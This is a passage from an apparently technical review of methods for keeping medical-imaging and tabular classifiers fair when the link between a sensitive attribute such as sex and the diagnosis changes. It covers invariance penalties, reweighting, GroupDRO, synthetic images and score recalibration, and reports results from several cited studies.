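
| Data | Equalized-odds gap: standard | Marginal | Class-conditional | AUROC: standard | Marginal | Class-conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Occupation (Dutch census) | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
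| Communities and Crime | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Credit default (Taiwan) | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Edema | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The contrast is sharpest on the Dutch data. Marginal invariance cut the parity gap from 0.30 to 0.01, but the equalized-odds gap rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Sex became harder to predict over everyone, with the AUROC falling from 0.77 to 0.52, but slightly easier to predict among people with the same outcome, where the AUROC rose from 0.77 to 0.79. The theory predicts this because the network can hide the difference in outcome rates only by treating men and women with the same outcome differently.

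Standard training already had a gap of only 0.05 on the Dutch data, so those results are better evidence that marginal invariance does harm than that class-conditional invariance helps. The evidence for class-conditional invariance is stronger on the X-rays, where it cut the gap from about 0.10 to 0.02 or less and lowered AUROC by only about 0.01. Communities and Crime is the exception, but its test set has only 400 rows and the results varied widely between runs.

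Marginal invariance also reduced the equalized-odds gap on the X-rays. The results at different penalty strengths suggest an explanation for this apparent counterexample.

| Task | Kind of invariance | Weak penalty | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edema | Marginal | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Edema | Class-conditional | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Cardiomegaly | Marginal | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Cardiomegaly | Class-conditional | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

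A medium marginal penalty seems to remove mostly the surplus information about sex that standard training picks up, while a strong one starts to interfere with predicting the disease. Men's and women's disease rates differed by only about 0.10 for edema and 0.08 for cardiomegaly, so little information about the disease was tied to sex. A developer who tuned the marginal penalty carefully could have done about as well here as with the strongest class-conditional penalty.

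No method removed the attribute completely. The team trained several kinds of new classifier to predict the attribute from each representation and recorded the best result. After class-conditional training, the AUROC among people with the same outcome was 0.53 to 0.57 on the tables and 0.59 to 0.62 on the X-rays, where 0.5 would mean complete removal. The attribute was harder to predict from the final scores. Among patients with the same edema diagnosis, the score alone predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.51, compared with 0.61 after standard training. Equalized odds depends only on the score, which helps explain why the gap was small even though the representation still contained some information about sex.

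The paper's averages do not match its list of individual runs. For class-conditional invariance, the list shows equalized-odds gaps of 0.06 to 0.07 on the Dutch data, slightly worse than standard training, and 0.41 to 0.48 on Adult, where the reported average is 0.08. The listed Adult runs also leaked far more of the attribute within each outcome, at 0.78 to 0.83 instead of 0.55, so they probably come from a different configuration that removed less of it. On the Dutch data, marginal invariance is much worse in both sets of figures. But the benefit of class-conditional invariance over standard training seems to depend on removing nearly all of the attribute.

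All these test sets, including those for the X-rays, had the same link as the training data. The team did change the population in one experiment on tabular data, where it trained models on data with equal outcome rates in both groups and tested them as the rates moved apart. The parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19 under marginal invariance. Under class-conditional invariance it grew from 0.01 to 0.32, as expected when outcome rates differ, while the equalized-odds gap fell from 0.05 to 0.03. In this experiment a link appeared after training, whereas this report is about a link that disappears. The proof covers both cases, but the X-ray results test neither.

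### When the disease causes the image

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows which fairness criteria follow from which causal diagrams. If groups differ only in how common the disease is, and images of patients with the same diagnosis have the same distribution in every group, then any model that uses only the image satisfies equalized odds without special training. Chest X-rays don't have the same distribution across sexes, even among patients with the same diagnosis, because they reveal sex independently of disease. Class-conditional training is meant to correct this by discarding the features that reveal sex.

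Makar and D'Amour show when removing sex within each diagnosis loses no accuracy that would survive a change in the link between sex and disease. If a network can isolate the disease features, a score based on them alone is the best possible when sex and disease are unlinked, because sex then adds no information about the disease. The score's average error also stays the same when the link changes, so no other model with an equally stable error can have a lower one. This explains their result, mentioned earlier, that the best model with a stable error satisfies equalized odds.

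Learning such a score also requires training data with every combination of diagnosis and sex, and rare combinations cause problems in practice. Makar and D'Amour found this in their CheXpert experiment, where sex and pneumonia were very strongly linked. Each training batch of 64 images would contain an average of about 17 women and two men with pneumonia. Two men are far too few to estimate a distribution, so the class-conditional MMD penalty was unreliable, and the network still relied somewhat on sex, though less than after standard training.

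A marginal penalty did worse. To equalize the scores of men and women, the network learned to use sex in the opposite direction from the association in the training data.

The most stable network came from a third penalty, which first gives each patient the weight

P(Y = y) × P(A = a) / P(Y = y, A = a)

In the running example, sick patients get a weight of 0.625 in group 1 and 2.5 in group 0, and healthy patients get 1.25 and 0.83. Each group of 1,000 then counts as 250 sick and 750 healthy patients, as at the new clinic. With equal disease rates, marginal invariance no longer conflicts with accuracy, and the penalty can compare all the men in a batch with all the women. The network trained this way had a lower AUROC than the standard and class-conditional networks when the link was the same as in training, but a higher AUROC on the test sets that differed most from the training data. The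 weights can become unstable when some combinations of group and diagnosis are very rare. Makar and D'Amour suggest comparing the class-conditional penalty on training and validation data, and switching to the weighted version if the two values differ a lot.

This experiment changed the link between the sensitive attribute and the label at test time, unlike the X-ray tests by Parikh and colleagues, so it is the more direct evidence for images.

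Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from individual patients. They call a model counterfactually invariant if its prediction would have been the same had the attribute been different:

f(X(a)) = f(X(a′))

Here X(a) is the image the patient would have had with attribute a. Nobody can observe both images, so the paper derives consequences that we can check in ordinary data. These consequences depend on the causal direction.

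If the diagnosis causes the image, a counterfactually invariant model's predictions are independent of the attribute among patients with the same diagnosis. The image features that the attribute does not affect are connected to it only through the diagnosis, so holding the diagnosis fixed blocks that path. If the image causes the diagnosis, and a hidden common cause links the diagnosis to the attribute, the predictions are independent of the attribute across all patients. The diagnosis is then a collider between the image features and the hidden cause, so holding it fixed would open a path between those features and the attribute.

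Class-conditional invariance is therefore the right target for predicting a biopsy result from a skin image. Marginal invariance may be the right target for predicting a dermatologist's verdict, because the image helps to cause the verdict. But if the attribute and the verdict are linked only because of how patients entered the dataset, class-conditional invariance is the right target for the verdict too.

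Veitch and colleagues tested this on text. In one task, a model predicted from a product review whether the product was tagged as clothing, and the attribute was the review's sentiment. The product causes the text, so in theory the class-conditional penalty should work better. That penalty made predictions less sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives, while the marginal penalty made them more sensitive.

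A model can pass the class-conditional test without being counterfactually invariant. It could flag group 1 patients who have one pattern and group 0 patients who have another. If the two patterns are equally common at each diagnosis, the error rates match, but many individuals would get a different result if their group changed. Changing a patient's sex is also hard to define. As Parikh and colleagues point out, it might alter anatomy, other illnesses and how the disease presents, and someone has to decide which of these to hold fixed. Makar and D'Amour avoid this problem by defining robustness in terms of average error across datasets.

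### The loss of calibration

A model with class-conditional invariance usually loses its calibration by group at the training hospital. In the running example, a network that keeps only the pattern gives the 50% score, which is wrong for both groups in training but correct once the link disappears.

On the edema task, the standard model's scores were accurate on average to within about one percentage point for each sex. After the strongest class-conditional training, scores were about 5 points too high for women and 2 points too low for men. Marginal invariance led to somewhat larger errors of 7 and 3 points. On the Dutch data, class-conditional training barely worsened calibration, probably because the standard model was already badly calibrated there. Sex could be predicted only moderately well from the inputs, so the standard model could not fully adjust its scores to the different rates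 for men and women.

How much this matters depends on whether the link will last. If the link disappears and overall prevalence also changes, the predicted odds are off by the same factor for everyone, so one correction fixes all the scores. If disease rates still differ between groups, the hospital can recalibrate each group separately, provided it knows the patient's group and the current rates.

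Pfohl and colleagues give the strongest reason not to impose equalized odds when the training data accurately represent the patients a model will serve. The most accurate model for each group is calibrated in that group but generally has error rates that differ between groups, so a difference in error rates does not by itself show that the model is poor. Forcing the rates to match would give patients less accurate estimates of their risk. This objection no longer holds when the link is about to disappear, because the training data then do not represent those patients.

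### Differences within a diagnosis

A single label can cover both mild and severe disease. Parikh and colleagues point out that if one group's patients are sicker, class-conditional invariance requires the network to hide that difference too. Suppose 60% of sick patients in group 1 have severe disease, compared with 20% in group 0, perhaps because doctors refer group 1's patients late. To make the groups look alike, the network can represent a third of the severe cases in group 1 as mild and a quarter of the mild cases in group 0 as severe, so that both groups appear to be 40% severe. It can also stop distinguishing mild from severe cases altogether.

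If severity differs between groups within a diagnosis, removing the attribute there causes the same problem that marginal invariance causes when disease rates differ between groups. The network again has to detect a patient's group in order to hide it. The harm would be greatest where doctors use the score to decide whom to treat first.

The guarantee of stable error rates can also fail here. A network that matched the groups at the old levels of severity will probably not match them if the new clinic refers everyone early. Veitch and colleagues prove that counterfactual invariance can discard features that depend on both the attribute and the label, even when those features would be useful everywhere.

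A weaker constraint can also equalize error rates. In a further test on the Dutch data, Parikh and colleagues aligned only the final scores within each outcome, not the representation. The equalized-odds gap was 0.02, about the same as with the full method, and AUROC was 0.88. A still weaker constraint, which matched only the average score within each outcome, left the gap at 0.05 to 0.08, no better than standard training.

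Every version of the method relies on the recorded diagnosis. If a hospital has missed many cases in group 0, the patients it recorded as healthy in that group include sick people who show signs of the disease. The penalty then pushes the network to make these patients resemble the truly healthy patients in group 1. The network can do this by suppressing the signs that would have revealed the missed cases.

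## Rebalancing the training data and recalibrating the scores

A standard network learns the link between group and disease from its training data. Developers can try to remove the link from the data by weighting some patients more heavily, then train the network as usual. In Müller and Berens's comparison, rebalancing beat adversarial removal on chest X-rays and took much less time. Developers can also train on the original data and correct the scores afterwards.

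### Weights that remove the link

Resampling draws patients with unequal probabilities so that rare kinds of patient appear more often in training. Reweighting has the same aim but multiplies each patient's error by a weight. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) uses the term joint balancing for the weights P(Y) × P(A) / P(Y, A), which Makar and D'Amour combined with a penalty. These weights also work without the penalty. In the running example, sick members of group 1 are 20% of all patients but would be 12.5% without the link, so each gets a weight of 0.125 / 0.20 = 0.625.

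| | Patients | Weight | Weighted count | Weighted count with the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, sick | 400 | 0.625 | 250 | 75 |
| Group 1, healthy | 600 | 1.25 | 750 | 75 |
| Group 0, sick | 100 | 2.5 | 250 | 75 |
| Group 0, healthy | 900 | 0.83 | 750 | 75 |

A network trained on the weighted data gives patients with the pattern a score of 50% in both groups, which is correct at the new clinic.

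Cruder kinds of balancing may leave the link in place. Equalising the size of the groups changes nothing here, because each already has 1,000 patients. Equalising the numbers of sick and healthy patients raises the disease rates to 67% in group 1 and 25% in group 0, so the odds of disease are still six times higher in group 1. Giving all four combinations of group and disease status the same total weight removes the link but raises the apparent disease rate to 50%. Patients with the pattern then get a score of 75%, which is too high by the same amount in both groups, so a single correction for overall prevalence fixes it.

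The weights make the 100 sick patients in group 0 stand for 250, so anything peculiar about them counts two and a half times as much. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², the 500 sick patients carry about as much information as 320 unweighted ones. Discarding patients instead of weighting them would leave only 800 of the 2,000.

Weights also don't correct a presentation disparity. In the earlier example of late referral, group and diagnosis were unrelated, so every weight would equal 1 and the model would still overestimate the risk of group 1 patients with the pattern.

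### Training for the worst group

Fixed weights prepare a model for one particular population. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or GroupDRO, prepares it for any mixture of the groups in the training data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, train the network to minimise the average loss in whichever group currently has the highest:

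minimise, over networks, the maximum over groups g of (average loss in g)

The groups are usually the combinations of attribute and diagnosis, so the running example has four. Training goes as follows:

1. Give every group the same weight.
2. Draw a batch and calculate the average loss for each group in it.
3. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η sets the speed of adjustment, and rescale the weights to add up to 1. Groups with a high loss gain weight.
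4. Adjust the network to reduce the weighted loss, then return to step 2.

In the running example, the best solution ignores the patient's group and makes the loss about equal for sick and healthy patients. It gives patients with the pattern a score of about 75%, almost the same score they get when the four combinations are weighted equally, and it needs the same correction for overall prevalence.

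If the distribution of images within each combination of attribute and label stays the same, accuracy at a new clinic is a weighted average of the accuracies in the four combinations. It therefore cannot fall below the accuracy in the worst combination, whether the link between attribute and label disappears or reverses.

GroupDRO can fail when a large network memorises its training images, because the loss is then close to zero in every group and the group weights have little effect. Sagawa and colleagues saw this when they trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Both GroupDRO and standard training reached only 41.1% accuracy in the worst group. With a much stronger penalty on large network parameters, which prevents memorising, GroupDRO reached 86.7% and standard training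 37.8%.

In a wider search over settings, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 88.9% for GroupDRO, 83.3% for resampling and 47.8% for standard training. Both methods lowered average accuracy from 94.9% to 92.9%. On a text task, resampling did slightly worse than standard training in the worst group (64.8% against 66.4%), while GroupDRO reached 77.7%.

Models still generalize poorly on small groups. In a bird photo task, the smallest group had only 56 training images, and accuracy on it was 15.4 percentage points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C / √n, with a constant C, to the loss of a group with n images, so that training focuses more on small groups. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

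### When balancing is the wrong correction

If the disease rates of 40% and 10% persist at the new clinic, a balanced model's score of 50% is wrong for both groups. But even when the link does disappear, balancing gives the best possible model only under certain conditions. Schrouff and colleagues prove that two are sufficient:

- Among patients with the same diagnosis, the disease features have no relation to the attribute.
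- Among patients with the same attribute, everything else in the image has no relation to the diagnosis or the disease features.

The running example meets both conditions, as does a task the team built by adding red or blue noise to handwritten digits and linking the colour to the label. On the digit task, standard training gave an accuracy of 0.94 with the link and 0.72 without it. After balancing, accuracy without the link was 0.88.

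The next experiment added a green cross whose position was also linked to the label, but balanced only the colour. Accuracy fell from 0.77 on the balanced training data to 0.65 when neither marker was linked to the label. Hospital data will often have the same problem. A developer who balances disease by sex may leave its link with age untouched, and the network can still use that link.

Balancing is also poorly suited to causal tasks, where the input helps to cause the label. Schrouff and colleagues predicted whether readers would rate a product review as helpful, after linking the ratings to an artificial change in common words. A model trained on data balanced only by rating had an accuracy of 0.66 with the link and 0.56 without it. Joint balancing raised the accuracy without the link only to 0.58.

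For such tasks they recommend applying a marginal invariance penalty to the original data. Models trained that way were more accurate overall than models trained on jointly balanced data with a penalty of similar strength. Adding the penalty after balancing can do harm because the rating is a common effect of the text and of whatever lies behind the artificial change. Balancing on the rating therefore creates an association between the useful features and the attribute, and the penalty then erases some of those features. By the same reasoning, a developer who predicts a dermatologist's verdict rather than a biopsy result should be wary of combining balancing with the penalty.

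### Choosing which groups to balance

Balancing the training data by sex can fail to close a gap in accuracy between men and women. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) shows how, using a design based on a real case in which a chest X-ray model worked better for one sex. Resampling by sex did not close that gap because the model was relying on chest drains and heart monitor wires, which were unequally distributed between men and women.

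In the CheXpert experiment, the label was pleural effusion and the shortcut was a pacemaker. Having a pacemaker matched the diagnosis in 95% of the images of one sex and 80% of the images of the other. In the test data, pacemakers had no relation to effusion. Accuracy under standard training fell from 0.90 on data with the link to 0.66 on data without it. On the data with the link, the gap between the sexes was 0.12, while the gap between patients with and without a pacemaker was only 0.06, so a developer would have blamed sex rather than pacemakers.

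The team built the same structure into handwritten digits, celebrity photographs and online comments, and trained 306 models with different groupings. The table shows average results for resampling and GroupDRO on test data without the link. "Second attribute" means sex in the X-ray experiment.

| Groups used for balancing | Accuracy in the worse half of the second attribute | Gap between the halves |
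|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 0.705 | 0.064 |
| Second attribute | 0.694 | 0.072 |
| Second attribute and label | 0.699 | 0.074 |
| Random groups | 0.693 | 0.075 |
| Shortcut and label | 0.779 | 0.032 |
| Shortcut and label, half of the group records wrong | 0.741 | 0.056 |
| Shortcut, second attribute and label | 0.792 | 0.020 |

Balancing by sex did no better than balancing random groups because both sexes were equally common and had the same rate of effusion. Balancing them therefore left the data's distribution unchanged and only made training less efficient. Alloula and colleagues calculated how close each grouping could bring the training data to the unlinked test data, and this distance correlated strongly with performance, at 0.73 to 0.97.

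Balancing the training data on pacemaker and diagnosis narrowed the gap between the sexes more than balancing on sex did. Adding sex as a third variable narrowed the gap slightly further, because the strength of the shortcut differed between men and women.

These results suggest that balancing can work with imperfect group records. Performance dropped noticeably only when more than 10% of the records were wrong, and it stayed above that of standard training even at 50%. Splitting groups more finely made little difference. A harder problem is that balancing requires the hospital to have recorded the shortcut, and few hospitals list pacemakers or monitor wires alongside their images. The team advises against balancing when nobody knows what causes the gap.

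In the running example, the link is between the attribute and the diagnosis themselves, so the right groups are their four combinations.

### Matching the link at the new site

A new site may keep part of the link, in which case full balancing goes too far. Roh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts*, instead adjust the training data to the link they find there. They measure it with the ordinary correlation coefficient, which for two yes-or-no variables is

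ρ = [P(Y=1, A=1) × P(Y=0, A=0) − P(Y=1, A=0) × P(Y=0, A=1)] / √(P(Y=1) × P(Y=0) × P(A=1) × P(A=0))

For the training hospital in the running example, this gives the earlier value of 0.35. As long as the group sizes and the overall disease rate stay the same, ρ is proportional to the difference between the groups' disease rates, which is 0.30 at this hospital.

This difference limits the accuracy of any model that satisfies demographic parity. If the groups are the same size, Zhao and Gordon's bound limits accuracy to 85% here. With disease rates of 30% and 20%, the limit rises to 95%, and with equal rates it disappears. Equalized odds imposes no such limit, but its trade-off with accuracy also worsened in simulations by Roh and colleagues.

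A developer who wants both kinds of fairness faces a tighter restriction. If neither the parity gap nor the gap in error rates may exceed ε, then

(difference in disease rates) × (TPR − FPR) ≤ 2ε

With a difference of 0.30 and ε = 0.05, TPR − FPR can be at most 0.33. A model that flags half of sick people and a sixth of healthy people would be right at this limit.

Training a network under a fairness constraint gives it the best compromise between accuracy and fairness that the old link allows. That compromise stays in place even when a better one becomes possible. The network described earlier, which learned to make errors even though its input included a perfect sign of disease, is an extreme case. In Roh and colleagues' simulations, the best compromise was worse when the attribute and label were strongly linked than when they were weakly linked.

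Their remedy is a sampling step before training:

1. Record the group and diagnosis of some patients at the new site. No images are necessary. The difference in disease rates is an estimate of the new link, and a confidence interval gives a range for it.
2. Find new shares for the four combinations of group and diagnosis that put the link within this range. Among the possible solutions, choose the one closest to the original shares. The group sizes and the overall disease rate may change slightly, by up to 10 percentage points in the experiments.
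3. Draw a new training set, giving each patient a weight of new share / old share.
4. Train any fairness algorithm on the new set.

The search in step 2 is hard to solve exactly, so the program solves a simpler approximation. If the link has vanished and the totals stay fixed, the only solution is the joint balancing weights from the first table. Suppose disease rates at the new clinic are 30% in group 1 and 20% in group 0. Sick patients then get weights of 0.75 in group 1 and 2 in group 0, and healthy patients get 1.17 in group 1 and 0.89 in group 0. With these weights, standard training gives patients with the pattern scores of 56% in group 1 and 43% in group 0, which are correct for the new clinic. A parity constraint in step 4 would change these scores again.

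The experiments used logistic regression on tabular data. In the main tests, the link between the sensitive attribute and the label was half as strong in the new data as in the original data. The figures below are for an algorithm called FairBatch. They show the largest difference between a group's rate of positive predictions and the overall rate.

| Training | Synthetic data | Reoffending (COMPAS) |
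|---|---|---|
| Standard, no fairness algorithm | 0.173 | 0.129 |
| FairBatch | 0.048 | 0.038 |
| Full balancing, then FairBatch | 0.055 | 0.094 |
| Sampling step, then FairBatch | 0.003 | 0.027 |

Full balancing probably did badly because it prepared the model for data with no link, when half of the link remained. If the link vanishes completely, the sampling step and full balancing have the same target, so the sampling step should lose its advantage over full balancing. In the test closest to a vanishing link, where the new data kept 10% of it, the gap was 0.108 with FairBatch alone and 0.003 with the sampling step added. But with another algorithm on COMPAS, where parity and equalized odds were joint goals, unfairness rose from 0.111 to 0.117 when the step was added.

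The method needs few new records. Roh and colleagues trained models on income data from the 1990s and tested them on data from the 2010s. Using 1,000 of the newer records, about 0.07% of the total, they estimated the difference between men and women as 0.140; the true difference was 0.147. In the running example, 500 patients from each group would be enough to estimate the difference to within about 0.05.

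The team also deliberately gave the program wrong estimates. The new data kept 60% of the original link, and the estimates ranged from 10% to 70%. The resulting models were more accurate than those trained with FairBatch alone throughout this range, and fairer when the estimate was above 30%. A moderate error therefore does little damage, but a developer who assumes that a link has nearly vanished when most of it remains can end up with a less fair model.

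Unlike TAP-GPPS, the method requires diagnoses from the new site. It also gives every patient in a combination the same weight, so it cannot adapt the model if, for example, sick patients at the new site have milder disease.

### Filling the gaps with synthetic images

Resampling can only repeat the patients a hospital already has, but generative models can add new images of rare combinations of sensitive attribute and label. Most recent work uses diffusion models, networks that learn to turn random noise into an image step by step, guided by a description such as "female, pulmonary oedema".

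Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, proposed generating synthetic images with the original disease frequencies but equal numbers of patients from each group for every disease. The synthetic images have no link between group and disease, but mixing them with the real ones only weakens the link in the combined data. If a developer adds 2,000 such images to the 2,000 in the running example, the groups' disease rates become 32.5% and 17.5%, which halves the original difference.

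The team trained chest X-ray models on CheXpert and tested them on images from the US National Institutes of Health. Synthetic data raised the average AUROC by 5.2% and reduced the gap between the sexes by 44.6%, both relative to the baseline. However, the generator in this comparison received only the diagnosis, not the patient's sex, so balancing the sexes within each disease cannot explain the gain, though more varied training images might.

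The skin experiment did use the patient's sex. The training data came from the United States and included at most 100 images from the rarer sex, and the test images came from Australia. Sensitivity for three skin cancers rose by 63.5% relative to the baseline, and the gap between the sexes became 7.5 times smaller. However, Ktena and colleagues had trained the generator partly on unlabelled Australian images, so it already had information about how photographs from the new site looked. The experiment also mainly tests a shortage of images from one sex, regardless of disease, and the US and Australian data differed in many other ways.

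Jia, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CIPHER*, add images of four kinds:

- new images with a given disease and no stated attribute;
- new images with a given disease and a chosen attribute;
- real images edited to change the attribute but not the disease;
- real images edited to change the disease but not the attribute.

To edit an image, the program works backwards to find a noise pattern that the diffusion model would turn into that image. It then generates the image again with one part of the description changed. Ideally, this yields images of the same patient with and without an effusion, which adds a combination missing from the training data and leaves the background unchanged.

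Jia and colleagues trained on 14,138 X-rays from CheXpert Plus and tested on 8,347 from MIMIC-CXR. The gap in AUROC between the best and worst age groups was 0.038 (35.8%) smaller than with disease-only synthetic images. The gap between racial groups fell by 0.028 (43.7%), and average AUROC rose by 0.001. On new CheXpert Plus patients, the age gap fell by 21.8% and the racial gap by 32.5%. On a set of skin images, the gap between skin tones fell by 61.6%, but they had fine-tuned the generator on all 10,480 images in the collection, which would include the test images.

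AUROC gaps are a poor measure of whether such methods solve the problem of a vanishing link between group and label, because a model can rely on a patient's group without changing the AUROC within that group. The smaller gaps suggest that the models rank patients better in the groups where they had performed worse, but do not show that the models have stopped using age or race.

Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, also measured an error rate, the share of patients with disease whom the model labels as having no finding. For each radiology report in their training data, they generated an X-ray for every combination of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups, 565,154 images in all. Training first on these and then on 66,000 real X-rays raised AUROC by an average of 6.5% across five hospital collections,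 compared with 2.7% when the two sets were mixed. Training in that order also reduced the gap in missed diagnoses between groups by an average of 19.3%.

For groups defined by sex and age, the gap in missed diagnoses was smallest with synthetic images alone, larger with the mixture and largest when training ended with real images. Perhaps the network relearns the links between patient attributes and disease in the hospital's data during the last stage. But Moroianu and colleagues kept each synthetic patient within five years of the original patient's age, so the synthetic images still contained the link between age and disease.

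The order of training mattered for lung scans too. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) found that adding 40,000 balanced synthetic images to 500 real ones made a COVID-19 classifier worse. Training on the synthetic images first and then on 585 real ones worked better than training on all 58,499 real images, especially for the worst-performing group. The test images seem to come from the same set the team used to train the image generator, so the size of this gain is uncertain.

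### Correcting the scores after training

Kina and Petersen start from the fact that a standard network adapts its scores to each group's disease rate. They argue that a shortcut is therefore a calibration error, and that developers can correct it by moving every group to a common prevalence. For a score r from a group with prevalence π, the score at a common prevalence π* is

(π*/π) × r / [(π*/π) × r + ((1 − π*)/(1 − π)) × (1 − r)]

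In the running example, patients with the pattern have scores of 67% and 25%, and the common prevalence is 25%.

- In group 1, the formula compares 0.625 × 0.67 = 0.42 with 1.25 × 0.33 = 0.42, so the new score is 50%.
- In group 0, it compares 2.5 × 0.25 = 0.625 with 0.83 × 0.75 = 0.625, so the new score is again 50%.

The four multipliers are the joint balancing weights. For a network that has fully learned the link, correcting the scores after training has the same effect as weighting the patients before it.

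Real scores are rarely so well calibrated, so Kina and Petersen fit a separate calibration curve for each group on validation data, with weights that make sick and healthy patients count equally. They also tried a training penalty that brings the groups' average scores together within each diagnosis, and it was the best of the methods that act during training. Parikh and colleagues had found a similar constraint no better than standard training on census data, where the gap was already small.

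The experiments used pneumothorax as the disease and a chest drain as the shortcut. In the training data, a drain appeared in 75% of the images with pneumothorax and 25% of those without it. In the table, the cases that fit the shortcut are sick patients with a drain and healthy patients without one, and the others contradict it. The team used two large pre-trained encoders, MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight, and left them frozen.

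| Network (CheXpert) | AUROC, cases that fit: before | After | AUROC, cases that contradict: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained network | 0.995 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.89 |

The rise from 0.23 to 0.73 overstates the benefit at a hospital where the link merely vanishes. If half the images there show a drain, about a quarter of the pairs of one sick and one healthy patient fit the shortcut, and another quarter contradict it. In the remaining pairs, both patients have a drain or neither does, and recalibration should leave their order unchanged. The overall AUROC would therefore rise by about (0.73 + 0.73 − 0.995 − 0.23) / 4, or 0.06.

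With the frozen encoders, the models performed better on cases that contradict the shortcut than on those that fit it. The correction may have gone too far, or a pneumothorax may be harder to see once a drain has begun to treat it.

The test set had only 100 images, divided equally among the four combinations, so each AUROC in the table compares 25 sick patients with 25 healthy ones. A standard formula gives a margin of error of about ±0.14 for an AUROC of 0.73. The drain labels for CheXpert came from another classifier, and the team kept only images which that classifier labelled with high confidence. Drains in the data were therefore probably easier to recognise than usual, which makes the shortcut easier to learn. Recalibrated standard training again performed best on a different collection.

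A chest drain is also a simpler case than a demographic attribute. It is a visible object that doctors insert to treat the disease, while sex and age affect the whole image and may change how the disease looks. The formula would not correct for those changes in appearance, because it adjusts only for differences in disease rates.

Unlike the balancing methods, recalibration requires knowing every new patient's group. Hospitals usually record sex and age, but race is often missing, and some hospitals may not allow a model to use it. But the correction is easy to update. If the link fades only partly, to rates of 30% and 20%, the hospital can enter these as separate target rates and obtain the correct scores of 56% and 43% without retraining. Recording the wrong group for a patient does more damage than leaving the score uncorrected. If the hospital records a group 1 patient with the pattern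 as group 0, the formula raises the score from 67% to 86%, when the true risk is 50%.

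## What happened when fair imaging models were tested at other hospitals

Most of the experiments so far deliberately changed one thing. When a hospital adopts a model from elsewhere, the patients, the scanners and the way staff record diagnoses can all differ at once, so a change in fairness may have little to do with the link between group and disease. Yang and colleagues studied such transfers between hospitals on a large scale in 2024.

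### 3,456 models from one hospital

They used six collections of chest X-rays. The label "no finding" means that the X-ray shows nothing abnormal.

| Collection | Place | Images | No finding | Effusion | Pneumothorax | Enlarged heart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston | 357,167 | 39.8% | 20.0% | 3.4% | 14.9% |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 222,792 | 10.0% | 38.6% | 8.7% | 12.1% |
| NIH | Bethesda | 112,120 | 53.8% | 11.9% | 4.7% | 2.5% |
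| SIIM | Bethesda | 11,582 | – | – | 28.4% | – |
| PadChest | Alicante | 144,478 | 34.9% | 5.9% | 0.3% | 9.5% |
| VinDr | Hanoi | 6,354 | 41.2% | 7.5% | 0.7% | 22.6% |

In the main experiments, the team trained models on the Boston images and tested them on the other five collections, which were treated as new hospitals. The team compared six algorithms: standard training, resampling, GroupDRO, adversarial removal of the attribute (DANN), a version of DANN that works within each diagnosis, and a moving average of the network's weights, a general technique unrelated to fairness.

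Each of the six algorithms ran on four labels and four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex combined with race), with 12 settings and three random starts for each combination, which produced 3,456 models.

Yang and colleagues measured fairness as the gap between groups in the rate of errors that would leave a sick patient untreated. For the three diseases, this is the false-negative rate, the share of sick patients whom the model misses. For "no finding", it is the false-positive rate, because a false positive there means telling a sick patient that the X-ray is clear. They compared patients aged 18 to 40 with those aged 80 to 100, Black with White patients, women with men, and Black women with White men. Equalized odds covers both error rates and this measure covers only one, but the team found that the gaps in the two rates mostly rose and fell together.

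### Closing the gap at home

On Boston test images, the best models from standard training had gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. The more accurately a new classifier could predict the attribute from a model's internal features, the larger that model's gap tended to be. For example, the correlation was 0.82 for age and "no finding" and 0.59 for sex and pneumothorax. Kim and colleagues found that how well an attribute can be predicted from a model's features is a poor guide to how much the model uses it. Both findings can hold because Kim and colleagues compared different attributes, while Yang and colleagues compared many models on the same attribute and label.

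Several algorithms closed these gaps. Models trained the standard way to detect an enlarged heart had a 20-point gap between the age groups, while models trained with GroupDRO or DANN had almost no gap and a similar AUROC.

Among the "no finding" models, those with smaller error gaps had larger differences in calibration between groups, with a correlation of −0.85 for age and −0.64 for race. Some trade-off between the two is unavoidable when the groups' disease rates differ.

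The team also used 32,259 skin images and 6,800 photographs of the retina to test models on data from the same source as their training data. The gaps on skin images were under 2 points, so there was little to correct. In detecting retinopathy, models trained the standard way had a gap of 43 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 60 to 80, but only 3 points between the sexes. The tests at other hospitals used only chest X-rays.

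### A fair model at home may be unfair elsewhere

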